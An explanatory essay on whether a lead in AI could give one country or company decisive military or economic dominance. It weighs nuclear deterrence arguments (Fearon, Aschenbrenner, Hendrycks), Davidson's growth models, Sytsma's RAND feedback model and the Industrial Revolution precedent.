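The premise that a lead in AI brings military dominance means that better AI would let the leader defeat or disarm any rival, including one with nuclear weapons, with losses it would accept. A leader that could defeat every non-nuclear country would be immensely powerful, but the nine countries with nuclear weapons could still refuse its orders. A leader that could destroy a nuclear rival only by losing its own ten largest cities would probably leave that rival alone. The weak version of the claim doesn't depend on the premise that a lead brings military dominance.

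### Why nuclear weapons are the hard case

*One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, James Fearon's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, 2025), explains the difficulty of turning an AI lead into military dominance. Fearon, a political scientist, follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons changed war chiefly because a state can use them against an enemy's population without first defeating its army.

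North Korea, for example, has about 2 percent of China's population and 7 percent of America's. Before nuclear weapons existed, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power was its ally. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, yet it can't safely invade the country or make it stop building weapons. Fearon compares war in the pre-nuclear world to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by running a risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may prevail even if its army is smaller.

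Nuclear weapons protect a state from attack only if some of them would survive one. Second-strike forces are weapons that a state hides or moves so that an enemy can't destroy them all at once, such as missiles carried by submarines and trucks. Assured retaliation is the near-certainty that enough of these weapons would survive to do unacceptable damage in return. When two rivals can both count on it, the result is mutual assured destruction. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by the blogger Pimpale, divides assured retaliation into three conditions: the victim's leaders must be able and willing to retaliate, some of their weapons must survive, and the retaliation must do harm that the attacker cares about. To overcome this deterrent, a leader in AI would have to remove at least one of these conditions.

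An attacker would need to be almost perfect to eliminate a rival's ability to retaliate. Suppose an attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of the rival's 60 launchers, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 60 is 0.99 to the power of 60, or about 55 percent.

| Number of launchers | Chance of destroying all, at 99% each | Chance of destroying all, at 99.9% each |
|---|---|---|
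| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 60 | 55% | 94% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

A rival can therefore protect itself by building more launchers, even if each is easy to find. But an attacker can combine imperfect tools. If each launcher carries one missile, a strike that destroys 99 percent of launchers and a missile defence that stops 90 percent of the remaining missiles would let through one missile in a thousand, which gives the odds in the last column. In reality, the chances would not be independent, because one mistaken assumption by the attacker could spare dozens of launchers at once, or one breakthrough could expose them all.

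### How AI might overcome a nuclear rival

In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and ample time to dig in, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a much shorter lead in superintelligence could matter as much because he expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

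At ten times the normal pace of technological progress, a lead of two or three years amounts to 20 or 30 years of technology, but a lead of six months amounts to only five years. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could still be enough for military dominance because the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down older militaries by hacking, before the leader had deployed its AI widely.

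The Gulf War can't show that a technological lead defeats nuclear weapons, because Iraq had none. Aschenbrenner thinks such a lead probably would defeat them. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. New science might also produce weapons nobody has yet imagined. As a sign of what missile defence can do, he mentions an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders stopped 99 percent of 300 missiles. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the three that got through would have caused three nuclear explosions.

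*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", or superiority in conflicts short of nuclear war, from a "strategic monopoly", in which one state has complete power to shape the world's future. Hendrycks concedes that a monopoly would probably require undermining mutual assured destruction, and that this would be difficult. The paper lists several "superweapons" that might do it, and allows for others not yet foreseen. On a Lawfare podcast, Hendrycks gave the example of a new missile defence scheme that would end mutual assured destruction, and called the prospect totally destabilising. Aschenbrenner concludes that America must win the race, but Hendrycks and his co-authors advise against a crash programme to build superintelligence, and expect rivals to sabotage any project that came close to such weapons.

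All of them, and some sceptics, accept that the strong version depends on overcoming nuclear deterrence. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two Carnegie Endowment scholars argue that overcoming deterrence matters more than any effect AI has on economies or conventional armies. They expect even a state with a massive lead in AGI to be unable to fully impose its will on a rival that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

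### Fearon's case that deterrence would survive

Fearon begins by objecting to arguments that credit a superintelligence with any power the laws of physics allow. Under that assumption, he argues, no defence could work, and the only sensible policy would be to destroy all AI research immediately. Racing to get such powers first would also be foolish, because nobody could trust even their own government with them. He therefore asks what a superintelligence could not do.

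An advanced AI could not break the laws of physics or predict a choice that a general makes by flipping a coin in private. It also could not forecast the outcome of a unique and very complicated event, because no one can get the information it would need. It would have trouble with tasks that require thousands of people to change what they do, since those people disagree and know things that they don't share.

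Fearon applies these limits to a disarming first strike. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at nearly the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned in an operation nobody can rehearse. Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which Fearon cites, argues that merging so much sensor data into one reliable picture may be computationally intractable, meaning no computer could do it in a useful time. The rival could use decoys to make the problem harder.

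A cyberattack might avoid some of this work by disabling the system leaders use to order a launch. Fearon thinks the damage would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. A state that feared such an attack could isolate its systems more strictly from outside networks and send its orders in codes from printed random tables.

He considers a perfect missile defence even less likely than a perfect first strike. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys are cheap. Countries can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. When the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences, Russia's worries about those defences seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop.

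Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* supports the point about randomness, observing that even a perfect intelligence can lose to an unpredictable enemy. The best possible player of rock-paper-scissors wins only a third of rounds against someone who chooses at random. But randomness only makes a submarine's course hard to predict, and an enemy whose sensors can see the submarine doesn't need to predict it. Geist's argument also has a limit, because computers often find good approximate answers to problems that are intractable in general, as they do when planning delivery routes. A good approximation may not be enough for a disarming strike, though, since a few missed launchers could destroy several cities.

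The point about rehearsal seems harder to answer. A navy could practise finding submarines, its own and its rival's, and learn over months whether its methods worked, but it could never practise destroying all of a rival's weapons in one morning.

Fearon's argument is weakest when the attack targets people. Asked what a state could do if AI could brainwash or extort the people who run its nuclear forces, he says he isn't sure. He considers mass mind control fanciful and adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in a world that had it. Extorting a few officers is much less fanciful, and spy agencies already try it. Even so, an attacker would need to corrupt people throughout the force, because one loyal submarine crew could still retaliate.

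Fearon accepts that AI could make a great difference in conventional war. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and an early user of AI on the battlefield might also take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear power doesn't consider vital. If China got much better targeting first, it might disable American forces in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon guesses that once several states have such systems, the technology will favour defenders, because an attacker has to cross open ground to take territory. His account therefore allows for subnuclear dominance, at least for a time, but not for a strategic monopoly.

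### Whether anyone can foresee what a superintelligence could do

Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh reject the idea of setting such limits. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, they write that an artificial superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Rendall and colleagues add that speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to conceive of, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine.

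The gorilla comparison is a good reply to anyone who is certain that nuclear deterrence would survive, but it is not evidence that deterrence would fail. If people can't foresee what a superintelligence could do, they also can't foresee what it would fail to do, how long its plans would take, or how well a rival could defend itself with slightly weaker AI. Someone who put the chance of a successful disarming strike at 2 percent should perhaps be less sure of that figure, but the comparison gives no reason to settle on 20 or 80 percent instead. On its own, it makes the premise impossible to assess. It also leaves out that humans spent thousands of generations developing tools and growing in number before they could overpower gorillas wherever they liked.

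A commenter on the LessWrong post *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* imagines an AI that does the work of 10 trillion unusually smart people, each running at 100 times human speed, with trillions of robot bodies around the world. Such an AI would not be omniscient and could not predict a coin flip. But one trillion robots would be enough to put about 2,800 in every square kilometre of ocean, and submarines would have trouble hiding from them, so the difficulty would be in building that many robots.

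Pimpale also gives a reason to think that people can foresee the first dangerous weapons. An early superintelligence would probably develop technologies already on the horizon first, because they are easier than unknown ones. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, some 30 years before anyone built one, although he got the details wrong. If Pimpale is right, a leader months ahead would mostly have the kinds of weapons that Fearon has considered. As the lead grows to decades of technology, Deudney and Singh's point becomes more important, but so does the risk Scott Alexander raised that the winner would lose control of its AI.

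### Inventing a weapon and fielding it

A design for a better weapon doesn't change the military balance until someone has tested it, built it in numbers and trained people or machines to use it. Armies fought the Gulf War with weapons they already had; the F-117, the American stealth aircraft that bombed Baghdad, first flew in 1981, a decade earlier. Fearon points out that even a brilliant idea for drone swarms needs factories, production methods and a thousand small decisions, and then thousands more before a military can use the result. Pimpale adds that a new weapon may require large amounts of energy and slow physical experiments, and may not work outside the laboratory.

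Former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig thinks the effect of AI on armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it. In *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, he compares a military that can't absorb AI to a person sitting before a feast with their jaw wired shut.

The value of a lead of months depends on how many weapons the leader needs to win. Suppose two countries can each build 1,000 of a new weapon a month, and one starts six months before the other. If 1,000 are enough to win, the first country has them when the second has none. If it takes 20,000, the first country reaches that number after 20 months, by which time the second has 14,000. The second country has also had more than a year to watch the build-up, hide its forces and look for countermeasures. The leader could avoid this outcome only if its factories grew much faster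 than the follower's, as Aschenbrenner expects.

Atomic bombs illustrate the problem. The United States first tested one in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not follow until August 1949. That four-year lead was long by the standards of AI in 2026, but a year after its first test the United States still had only around ten bombs.

Software can spread through a military far faster than hardware. A new hacking tool, or a better program for analysing signals from sensors already at sea, could be in use within days, so a lead of months would matter most on these routes to dominance. But Fearon expects cyberattack, the fastest of them, to have only temporary effects on nuclear forces. Nuclear powers have prepared for the loss of their leaders and communications. British missile submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed.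 The Soviet Union built the "dead hand" system, which Rendall and colleagues cite as a precedent for automating the decision to launch. They suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, so an AI lead could make nuclear war more likely without giving the leading actor any real protection.

Delays also affect the defender, which is the best objection to Fearon's confidence in countermeasures. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines over many years. In this scenario, before the last one first went on patrol, sensing technology would already be 50 years ahead of what planners had expected by the time that submarine retired. A navy could not redesign its fleet nearly that fast, but it could keep its submarines in better-protected waters or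 rely more on other weapons.

How likely this is depends on whether AI can speed up military science, and in February 2026 Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of its effect on any science. AI was showing promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make submarine detectors more practical, but nobody had confirmed a breakthrough. They contrast Microsoft's chief executive, who wanted to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25, with the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warned that better predictions from wrong theories might slow science down. Even with faster science, a navy would have to spread new detectors across whole oceans. A lead of a few months is unlikely to be enough for that, though a lead of several years might be if factories also became much faster.

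### Being able to disarm a rival and daring to try

The leader in an AI race could have the means to disarm a rival without knowing it. If advisers told a president that a first strike had a 95 percent chance of success, the figure would come from simulations of something that had never happened. AI might produce better simulations, but Fearon notes that it would be very hard to tell whether they were better or badly misleading. Even if the figure were right, a strike would carry a one-in-twenty chance of nuclear retaliation. Cyberwar adds to the doubt, because a military that suspects its systems have been hacked can't be sure that any complicated operation will work.

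The early Cold War suggests that some leaders would hold back even with much better odds. According to Pimpale, until the mid-1950s only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several hawks, including senior officers, called for a preventive war before the Soviet Union could catch up, but the idea went no further than a strategy exercise. President Eisenhower objected to the likely number of deaths, saying "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Pimpale therefore counts an advantage as decisive only if its owner is plausibly willing to use it. Bostrom's definition requires only the capacity, so by his standard the United States may have come closer to a decisive strategic advantage than its behaviour suggests.

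A leader might hope to win by threats alone. According to Rendall and colleagues, Aschenbrenner seems to assume that America could either frighten China into accepting its terms or disarm it and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. They doubt that either would be easy. Threats are especially difficult when the advantage depends on secrecy. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that still work after a state reveals them, such as nuclear weapons, from those that stop working once the enemy knows about them. A new way of finding submarines may well be of the second kind. The rival would have no reason to give in unless the leader showed that it could find the submarines, but the rival would then change how it hides them.

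Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND volume, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than its actual capabilities. A government that wrongly believed its submarines had become detectable might concede an important issue or launch its missiles before it lost them.

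## From an AI lead to economic dominance

A country could become dominant without attacking or threatening anyone if its economy grew far larger than all the others combined. It could then outspend every rival on research, weapons and spacecraft. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), the researcher Tom Davidson argues that the leader in AI might achieve this growth without breaking any international norm. He calls the argument tentative and does not address whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

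### How a larger economy could pull away

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, with output doubling about every 30 years. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and would remain so if both grew at the same rate.

Davidson expects growth to become superexponential once AI and robots can do physical as well as mental work. A country today can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI, it could spend the output on chips and robots, which would produce more output to spend on more chips and robots. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes a similar loop over the last 10,000 years, in which extra output supported more people, more people produced more ideas, and the growth of world output sped up. The loop weakened when people in richer countries began having fewer children, and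 income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years.

To show what acceleration does to a lead, Davidson uses hyperbolic growth, which has the same form as the earlier formula for AI ability with p equal to 2:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y(t) is a country's output after t years, and Y0 is its output at the start. An economy's growth rate at any moment is a constant, k, times its current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Suppose k is 0.01, the leader starts with an output of 2, and the follower starts with 1.

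| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The leader's growth rate rises from 2 percent a year at the start to 10 percent in year 40, while the follower's rises only from 1 percent to 1.7 percent. The ratio of the leader's economy to the follower's therefore rises, even though the follower is always 50 years behind.

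In an example from Davidson, one country's output is 50 percent larger than another's and both grow by 3 percent a year, so the larger one is about 14 years ahead. If both later follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings. The leader's output is then 128 times as large and makes up more than 99 percent of their combined output. Davidson thinks that with the best possible technology, economies could double in weeks.

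### Trade and the need for half the world economy

The formula treats each country separately, but countries that trade grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded freely with each other, they would form an economy three times as large, which would outgrow the United States under the same formula. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. A country with less could not get past half by bargaining either, because the others could refuse its terms and still grow faster.

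*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* suggests that the United States might use its lead in AI to produce more than half of world output, and cites Britain as a precedent. According to a note in the essay's LessWrong version, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now about 1 to 3. Multiplying that by eight gives 8 to 3, or about 72 percent of world output. The same calculation for China gives two thirds.

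The eightfold rise overstates how much industrialization increased Britain's share of world output, because most of those four centuries preceded it. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain already had about 3 percent of world output in 1700, so its share rose less than threefold in the industrial period. A threefold rise would bring the United States to exactly half of world output.

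Davidson's other route is an alliance. He puts the United States at about 25 percent of world output, the European Union at 15, Japan at 4, Britain at 3, Canada at 2 and Australia at 1.5. The total is 50.5 percent, so the bloc would lose its majority without Canada.

Such a small majority would also give the leader little advantage for a long time. Under the hyperbolic formula, a leader that starts r times as large as its rival is 1 + M(r − 1) times as large once it has grown M-fold. A bloc with 50.5 percent of world output would have to grow about 450-fold before it was ten times as large as the rest of the world. A country with 8/11 of world output would need to grow only about fivefold. If a shortage of energy or materials stopped growth after a hundredfold increase, the bloc with the narrow majority would never become dominant.

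### Dependence on foreign suppliers

No country makes everything its economy needs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make most of those chips. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what these companies know.

Davidson accepts that ending trade would hurt the leader but thinks a determined leader might accept the loss. In his example, a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy doubled every year or every week, it would soon recover. It could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to end trade to get a deal that let it keep pulling ahead.

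The reply depends on both sides losing the same share of their output. If a leader with 60 percent of world output fell to a third of its former size while the rest of the world fell only to half, their outputs would be equal. A leader in AI that imported its chips could easily suffer the larger loss.

Davidson himself raised a related problem in the LessWrong discussion. If the leading AI company needed ASML's help to build better chip machines, ASML could demand most of the profit, since it could wait six months and deal with the company in second place. Kokotajlo replied that superintelligent AI would find a way around a stubborn supplier. It could steal ASML's data, buy ASML, or pay ASML's suppliers to work for the AI company instead. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because firms like ASML keep secrets on machines with no internet connection and in their employees' heads. He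 also thought copying ASML's factories would take months even with much better AI, because ASML built them up from many years of its suppliers' output.

### Whether followers could copy fast enough

Davidson finds the objection about diffusion the most convincing. In the twentieth century, Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States because they could adopt technologies that others had invented. Followers could do the same with robots and new factories, and sellers can't easily stop buyers from taking robots apart to learn how they work.

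The leader's own companies would make the spread of its know-how hard to stop. When an American firm sells advanced machinery to a German one, both firms gain, but Germany also learns how to make such machinery. This weakens the US lead, but the American firm doesn't bear that loss, so it has no reason to refuse. To stop the spread, the US government would have to ban many profitable deals, which would make the country poorer in the short run. Davidson thinks Americans would dislike a policy that cut off friendly democracies and made everyone poorer, including themselves.

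He also expects much of the new industry to develop outside the leading country. American AI could supply almost unlimited mental work, but most of the world's factories, mines and workers are elsewhere. The most profitable use of the AI would often be to tell German workers, for example, how to build better robots with German machines. Those robots would build the next generation in Germany too. American companies might take much of the profit, but the German government could tax the output and German engineers could study the machines.

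Two kinds of actor might still make the effort. A small group that had seized power in the leading country could use obedient AI to run the government and economy, which would let it block trade that would spread its technology. Or the United States and its allies could extend their controls on chip exports into a general policy of outgrowing authoritarian countries. Davidson thinks the alliance is more likely to do so.

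Kokotajlo thought all this overrated the followers. If the leader's technology advances at 100 times the normal pace, he argued, human engineers in other countries will still take months or years to understand a new product, by which time it will be obsolete. Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying as well as inventing, and that someone copying a product starts with more clues than its inventor did. They turned out to be imagining different scenarios. In Kokotajlo's, one country had superintelligence and the others had nothing close to it, while in Davidson's the others had bought access to the leader's AI or had AI almost as good.

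Davidson then conceded that Germany, with second-best AI, might not be able to copy the leader quickly enough in a very fast intelligence explosion. He estimated that a six-month lead might then be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. But he expected the leader's software to eventually stop improving so quickly, and Germany would then get AI about as good. Germany could catch up if industry still had many years of expansion ahead. Kokotajlo expected industry to grow so fast that the leader would already have more than half of the world's useful output by the time Germany's AI caught up. He thought even a country as small as Israel could outgrow everyone else if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

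The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly machines can build more machines. During a six-month monopoly on the best AI, an economy that doubles every year grows by about 40 percent, and one that doubles every month grows 64-fold. The lags between AI developers in 2026 were mostly between three and eight months, so to achieve economic dominance the leader would need its economy to double almost monthly, or a way to make its monopoly last. Slower industrial growth would give followers time to get good AI while they still had most of the factories.

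### What Davidson concludes

The essay's last objection is that people might not form a coalition if they expected it to split after winning. If 100 people controlled equal shares of the world economy, 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that some people would take the risk and others might use AI to make binding promises not to split again. He is more persuaded by two other replies, that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a coalition together, and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. A LessWrong reader doubted that a government could do this, because governments get much of their power from their populations, which might be poor and weak once a small elite owned the machines.

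Davidson thinks a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it had more than half of world output, accepted short-term losses, stayed united and worked hard to keep its technology from spreading abroad. He is unsure whether the spread of technology would keep an American-led bloc below 90 percent of world output. He also thinks a leader might make a temporary advantage permanent by taking resources in space.

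In an exchange about the essay, Sam Winter-Levy raised his argument about nuclear deterrence with Davidson, pointing out that the American economy is already about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but replied that such a large economic lead would bring a large technological lead, which would probably let the leader destroy its rivals' ability to retaliate at some point. The economic route to dominance would then depend on the military one.

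### One company against the world

Davidson also finds it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow everyone else. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then control nearly all the world's capacity for mental work, but other people would still own nearly all the factories, power stations and machines. He values this physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four years of world output. A company could not buy half of that even if it spent $1 trillion a year.

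The company leading in AI might be able to gain economic dominance by building machines that can make more machines. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of these machines and has nine months before a competitor's AI catches up. If the stock doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion, which is more than everyone else has. If it doubles once a year, as Davidson estimates it would just after AGI, the company ends up with about $1.7 trillion, or less than half a percent of the world's total.

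A reader pointed out that the doublings could get faster. Machines that took 2.4 months to double at first could still complete nine doublings in about nine months if their growth rate doubled after every three doublings. The same reader asked why the timeline should start at AGI, when AI would soon be much better. Davidson then edited the essay to say that the company's chances depend on the AI that exists after a burst of software progress, since that AI would be better at designing fast-copying robots. He came to see the scenario as more plausible than he had first thought but would still bet against it.

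A company has one advantage over a country in that its managers can refuse any sale that would help a competitor. But its government would have strong national security reasons to step in before it owned most of the world's industry. Present-day construction is also far too slow for monthly doubling. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, cites building times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre.

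### A model of leads that feed themselves

RAND published Tobias Sytsma's report in February 2026 to work out when economic feedback turns an early lead into a decisive economic advantage. Davidson's formula needs one number for each economy. Sytsma follows three gaps between a leader and a follower: in the quality of their AI (Δx), in how widely their economies use it (Δz) and in the hardware available to run it (Δh). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means that the two sides are equal and 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. Three equations give the change in each gap per year:

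Δx′ = φ + λxΔx + βΔz

Δz′ = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Δh′ = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which fades after a few months or years, and Δy is the gap in income. The table defines the other symbols and gives the ranges Sytsma uses in his simulations, along with his values for an illustrative case he calls the "stable gap".

| Symbol | Meaning | Range | "Stable gap" |
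|---|---|---|---|
| λx | Whether a gap in AI quality closes (negative) or widens (positive) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | −0.15 |
| λz | The same for the use of AI | −0.36 to −0.09 | −0.15 |
| λh | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 | −0.15 |
| β | How much wider use improves the AI | 0 to 1 | 0.2 |
| ρ | How much better AI leads to wider use | 0 to 1 | 0.4 |
| μ | How much a richer leader adds to its hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
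| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.4 |

The sign of λx matters most. If it is negative, imitation by followers narrows a gap in AI quality faster than the leader's better AI widens it by speeding up its own improvement. At −0.14, for example, the gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. If λx is positive, as in an intelligence explosion, the leader's self-improvement outpaces imitation and the gap widens.

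A lead can feed itself even when λx is negative. Suppose a leader's AI is in so many hospitals and factories that it improves faster from experience, and the improvements persuade still more hospitals and factories to use it. Sytsma calls this loop a flywheel. When hardware is plentiful, the gaps widen if

βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of the loop, and the right side is the strength of the forces that close the gaps. In the "stable gap" case, the left side is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and the right side is 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, so the leader's advantage grows. In the long run, the logarithmic gaps double about every five years.

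When hardware is scarce, the leader can't use its AI as widely as it would like, and the AI improves only from the use that the hardware allows. The leader can still pull away by spending its extra income on more hardware. If investment responds quickly to profits, the gaps widen when

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

With the same "stable gap" values, the left side is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. The right side is larger, at −0.15 × (−0.15 + 0.05) = 0.015, so the gaps close. A shortage of chips or electricity can therefore determine whether an early lead grows or shrinks, even if the AI is the same.

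The follower would catch up slowly, however. The slowest part of the gap takes about 32 years to halve, so a follower with a fourfold disadvantage could still have a twofold one a generation later. The gaps would widen instead if μ rose only slightly, from 0.05 to 0.065, meaning that the leader put somewhat more of its extra income into hardware. Sytsma gives 0.3 to 10 percent of a country's output as the range of spending that μ represents, so a wartime level of investment could easily raise μ by that much.

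### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, and for some there is no historical evidence. Sytsma therefore ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. In half of them, investment responded quickly to profits, and in the other half it responded slowly. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months.

In every group, about 20 to 24 percent of runs converged, meaning the leader and follower tended back towards equality. In 39 to 62 percent, depending on the group, the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years. To open that gap from equality, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. A longer head start hardly changed the share of runs that converged, but it made extreme gaps more common. With quick investment, the share that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46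 percent with a three-month head start to 62 percent with a two-year one.

In 96 percent of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, λx was positive, meaning that better AI sped up its own improvement. These runs took about ten years on average to reach the gap. Another 80 runs reached it because the leader kept investing its income in hardware, and two because of the flywheel alone. The flywheel rarely produced the gap by itself because wide use of AI soon creates a shortage of hardware.

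These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made about 62 percent of the draws positive. In his model every positive value makes the gaps widen, so those runs diverged regardless of the other parameters. If the range had stopped at 0.10, only a quarter of the draws would have been positive. Sytsma presents the simulations as showing what could happen under different assumptions, and doesn't claim that each assumption is equally likely.

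The results differ greatly depending on the sign of λx. Roughly 1,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a negative value, and only 82 of those, or about one in 18, reached a hundredfold gap. More than half of the negative runs converged. The model therefore gives little support to predictions of extreme dominance if imitation is stronger than AI self-improvement, and a great deal if it is weaker, but the latter condition is close to what the strong version assumed at the start.

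Divergence in the model can also be mild. In the runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only 1.3 times the follower's. A leader 30 percent richer than its main rival would have more influence, which is consistent with the weak version, but could not overrule anyone.

The upper limit of 0.50 for λx is the least secure number. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software now improves fast enough to double its effective computing power every six months, and that automated research would speed this up about fourfold. He then assumes that half of software progress affects the economy's technology and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after followers imitate it. This gives a yearly rate at which the leader would pull away, but the equations multiply λx by the existing gap, so the leader pulls away faster as the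 gap grows. Sytsma also notes that followers may catch up faster when they are further behind, in which case the gap would become very large but remain finite.

He then tested what would happen if the follower acted once the leader was five times as rich. The most forceful policy, which he calls full-stack denial, combines tight limits on advanced chips with restrictions on the supplies needed to build more hardware. In its strong form, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 92.8 percent of cases without self-reinforcing AI, but in only 11.5 percent of cases with it. This is because, in his equations, strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so most positive values stay positive, but it also weakens the investment loop on which the cases without self-reinforcing AI depend.

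Milder policies that limit the leader's sales to other countries did much worse. Even their strong form prevented only 19.3 percent of the cases without self-reinforcing AI and 0.8 percent of those with it. Acting early worked better than acting late in most cases, although a follower with a fifth of the leader's income might struggle to deny the leader anything. Denial would be most realistic for a follower whose allies made something essential, as the Netherlands makes chipmaking machines.

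Other simplifications affect all of these figures. The main model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, that the parameters never change and that nobody loses control of the AI. It also leaves out trade between the two sides, except for capital flows, although trade is central to Davidson's argument. Sytsma's conditions are more useful than his percentages because they identify quantities that people could try to measure as AI spreads, such as how much a model improves from use and how much of their revenue AI companies reinvest in hardware.

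### The Industrial Revolution as a precedent

Davidson and many others compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, which made some countries far richer than the rest. Historians call the result the Great Divergence. By rough estimates, income per person in Britain was five times Mali's in 1800 and is 25 times Mali's today. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper, examines whether AI could cause a second divergence, and presents American leadership in investment and AI performance as a reason to expect the United States to be on the richer side.

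The first divergence didn't produce a single winner. By 1870, according to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*, American industrial workers were 50 percent more productive than British ones, and by the eve of the First World War they were twice as productive. Britain's growth in output per person had slowed from 2 percent a year to little more than 1 percent. The blog post *Britain Was Too Small* argues that the Industrial Revolution is best understood at the level of Western Europe as a whole. Britain started it but gained little on its neighbours, while Western Europe gained far more on the rest of the world.

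Britain tried to keep its technology from spreading abroad. Until 1824 its laws forbade skilled craftsmen to emigrate, and until 1843 it restricted the export of many machines. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and left for the United States, and within a few years he was spinning cotton in Rhode Island. The controls probably slowed imitation but did not prevent it.

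Under a complete ban on trade, Britain would have lost much of what it gained from its head start. *Britain Was Too Small* estimates that British income per person rose by 45 percent between the 1760s and the 1850s, and would have risen by only 5 percent without easy access to foreign markets. British military power helped secure that access. If the leader in AI also depended on foreign customers and materials, it would face the same choice between growing rich through trade and keeping its methods to itself. It could avoid that choice only if its machines could supply nearly everything at home.

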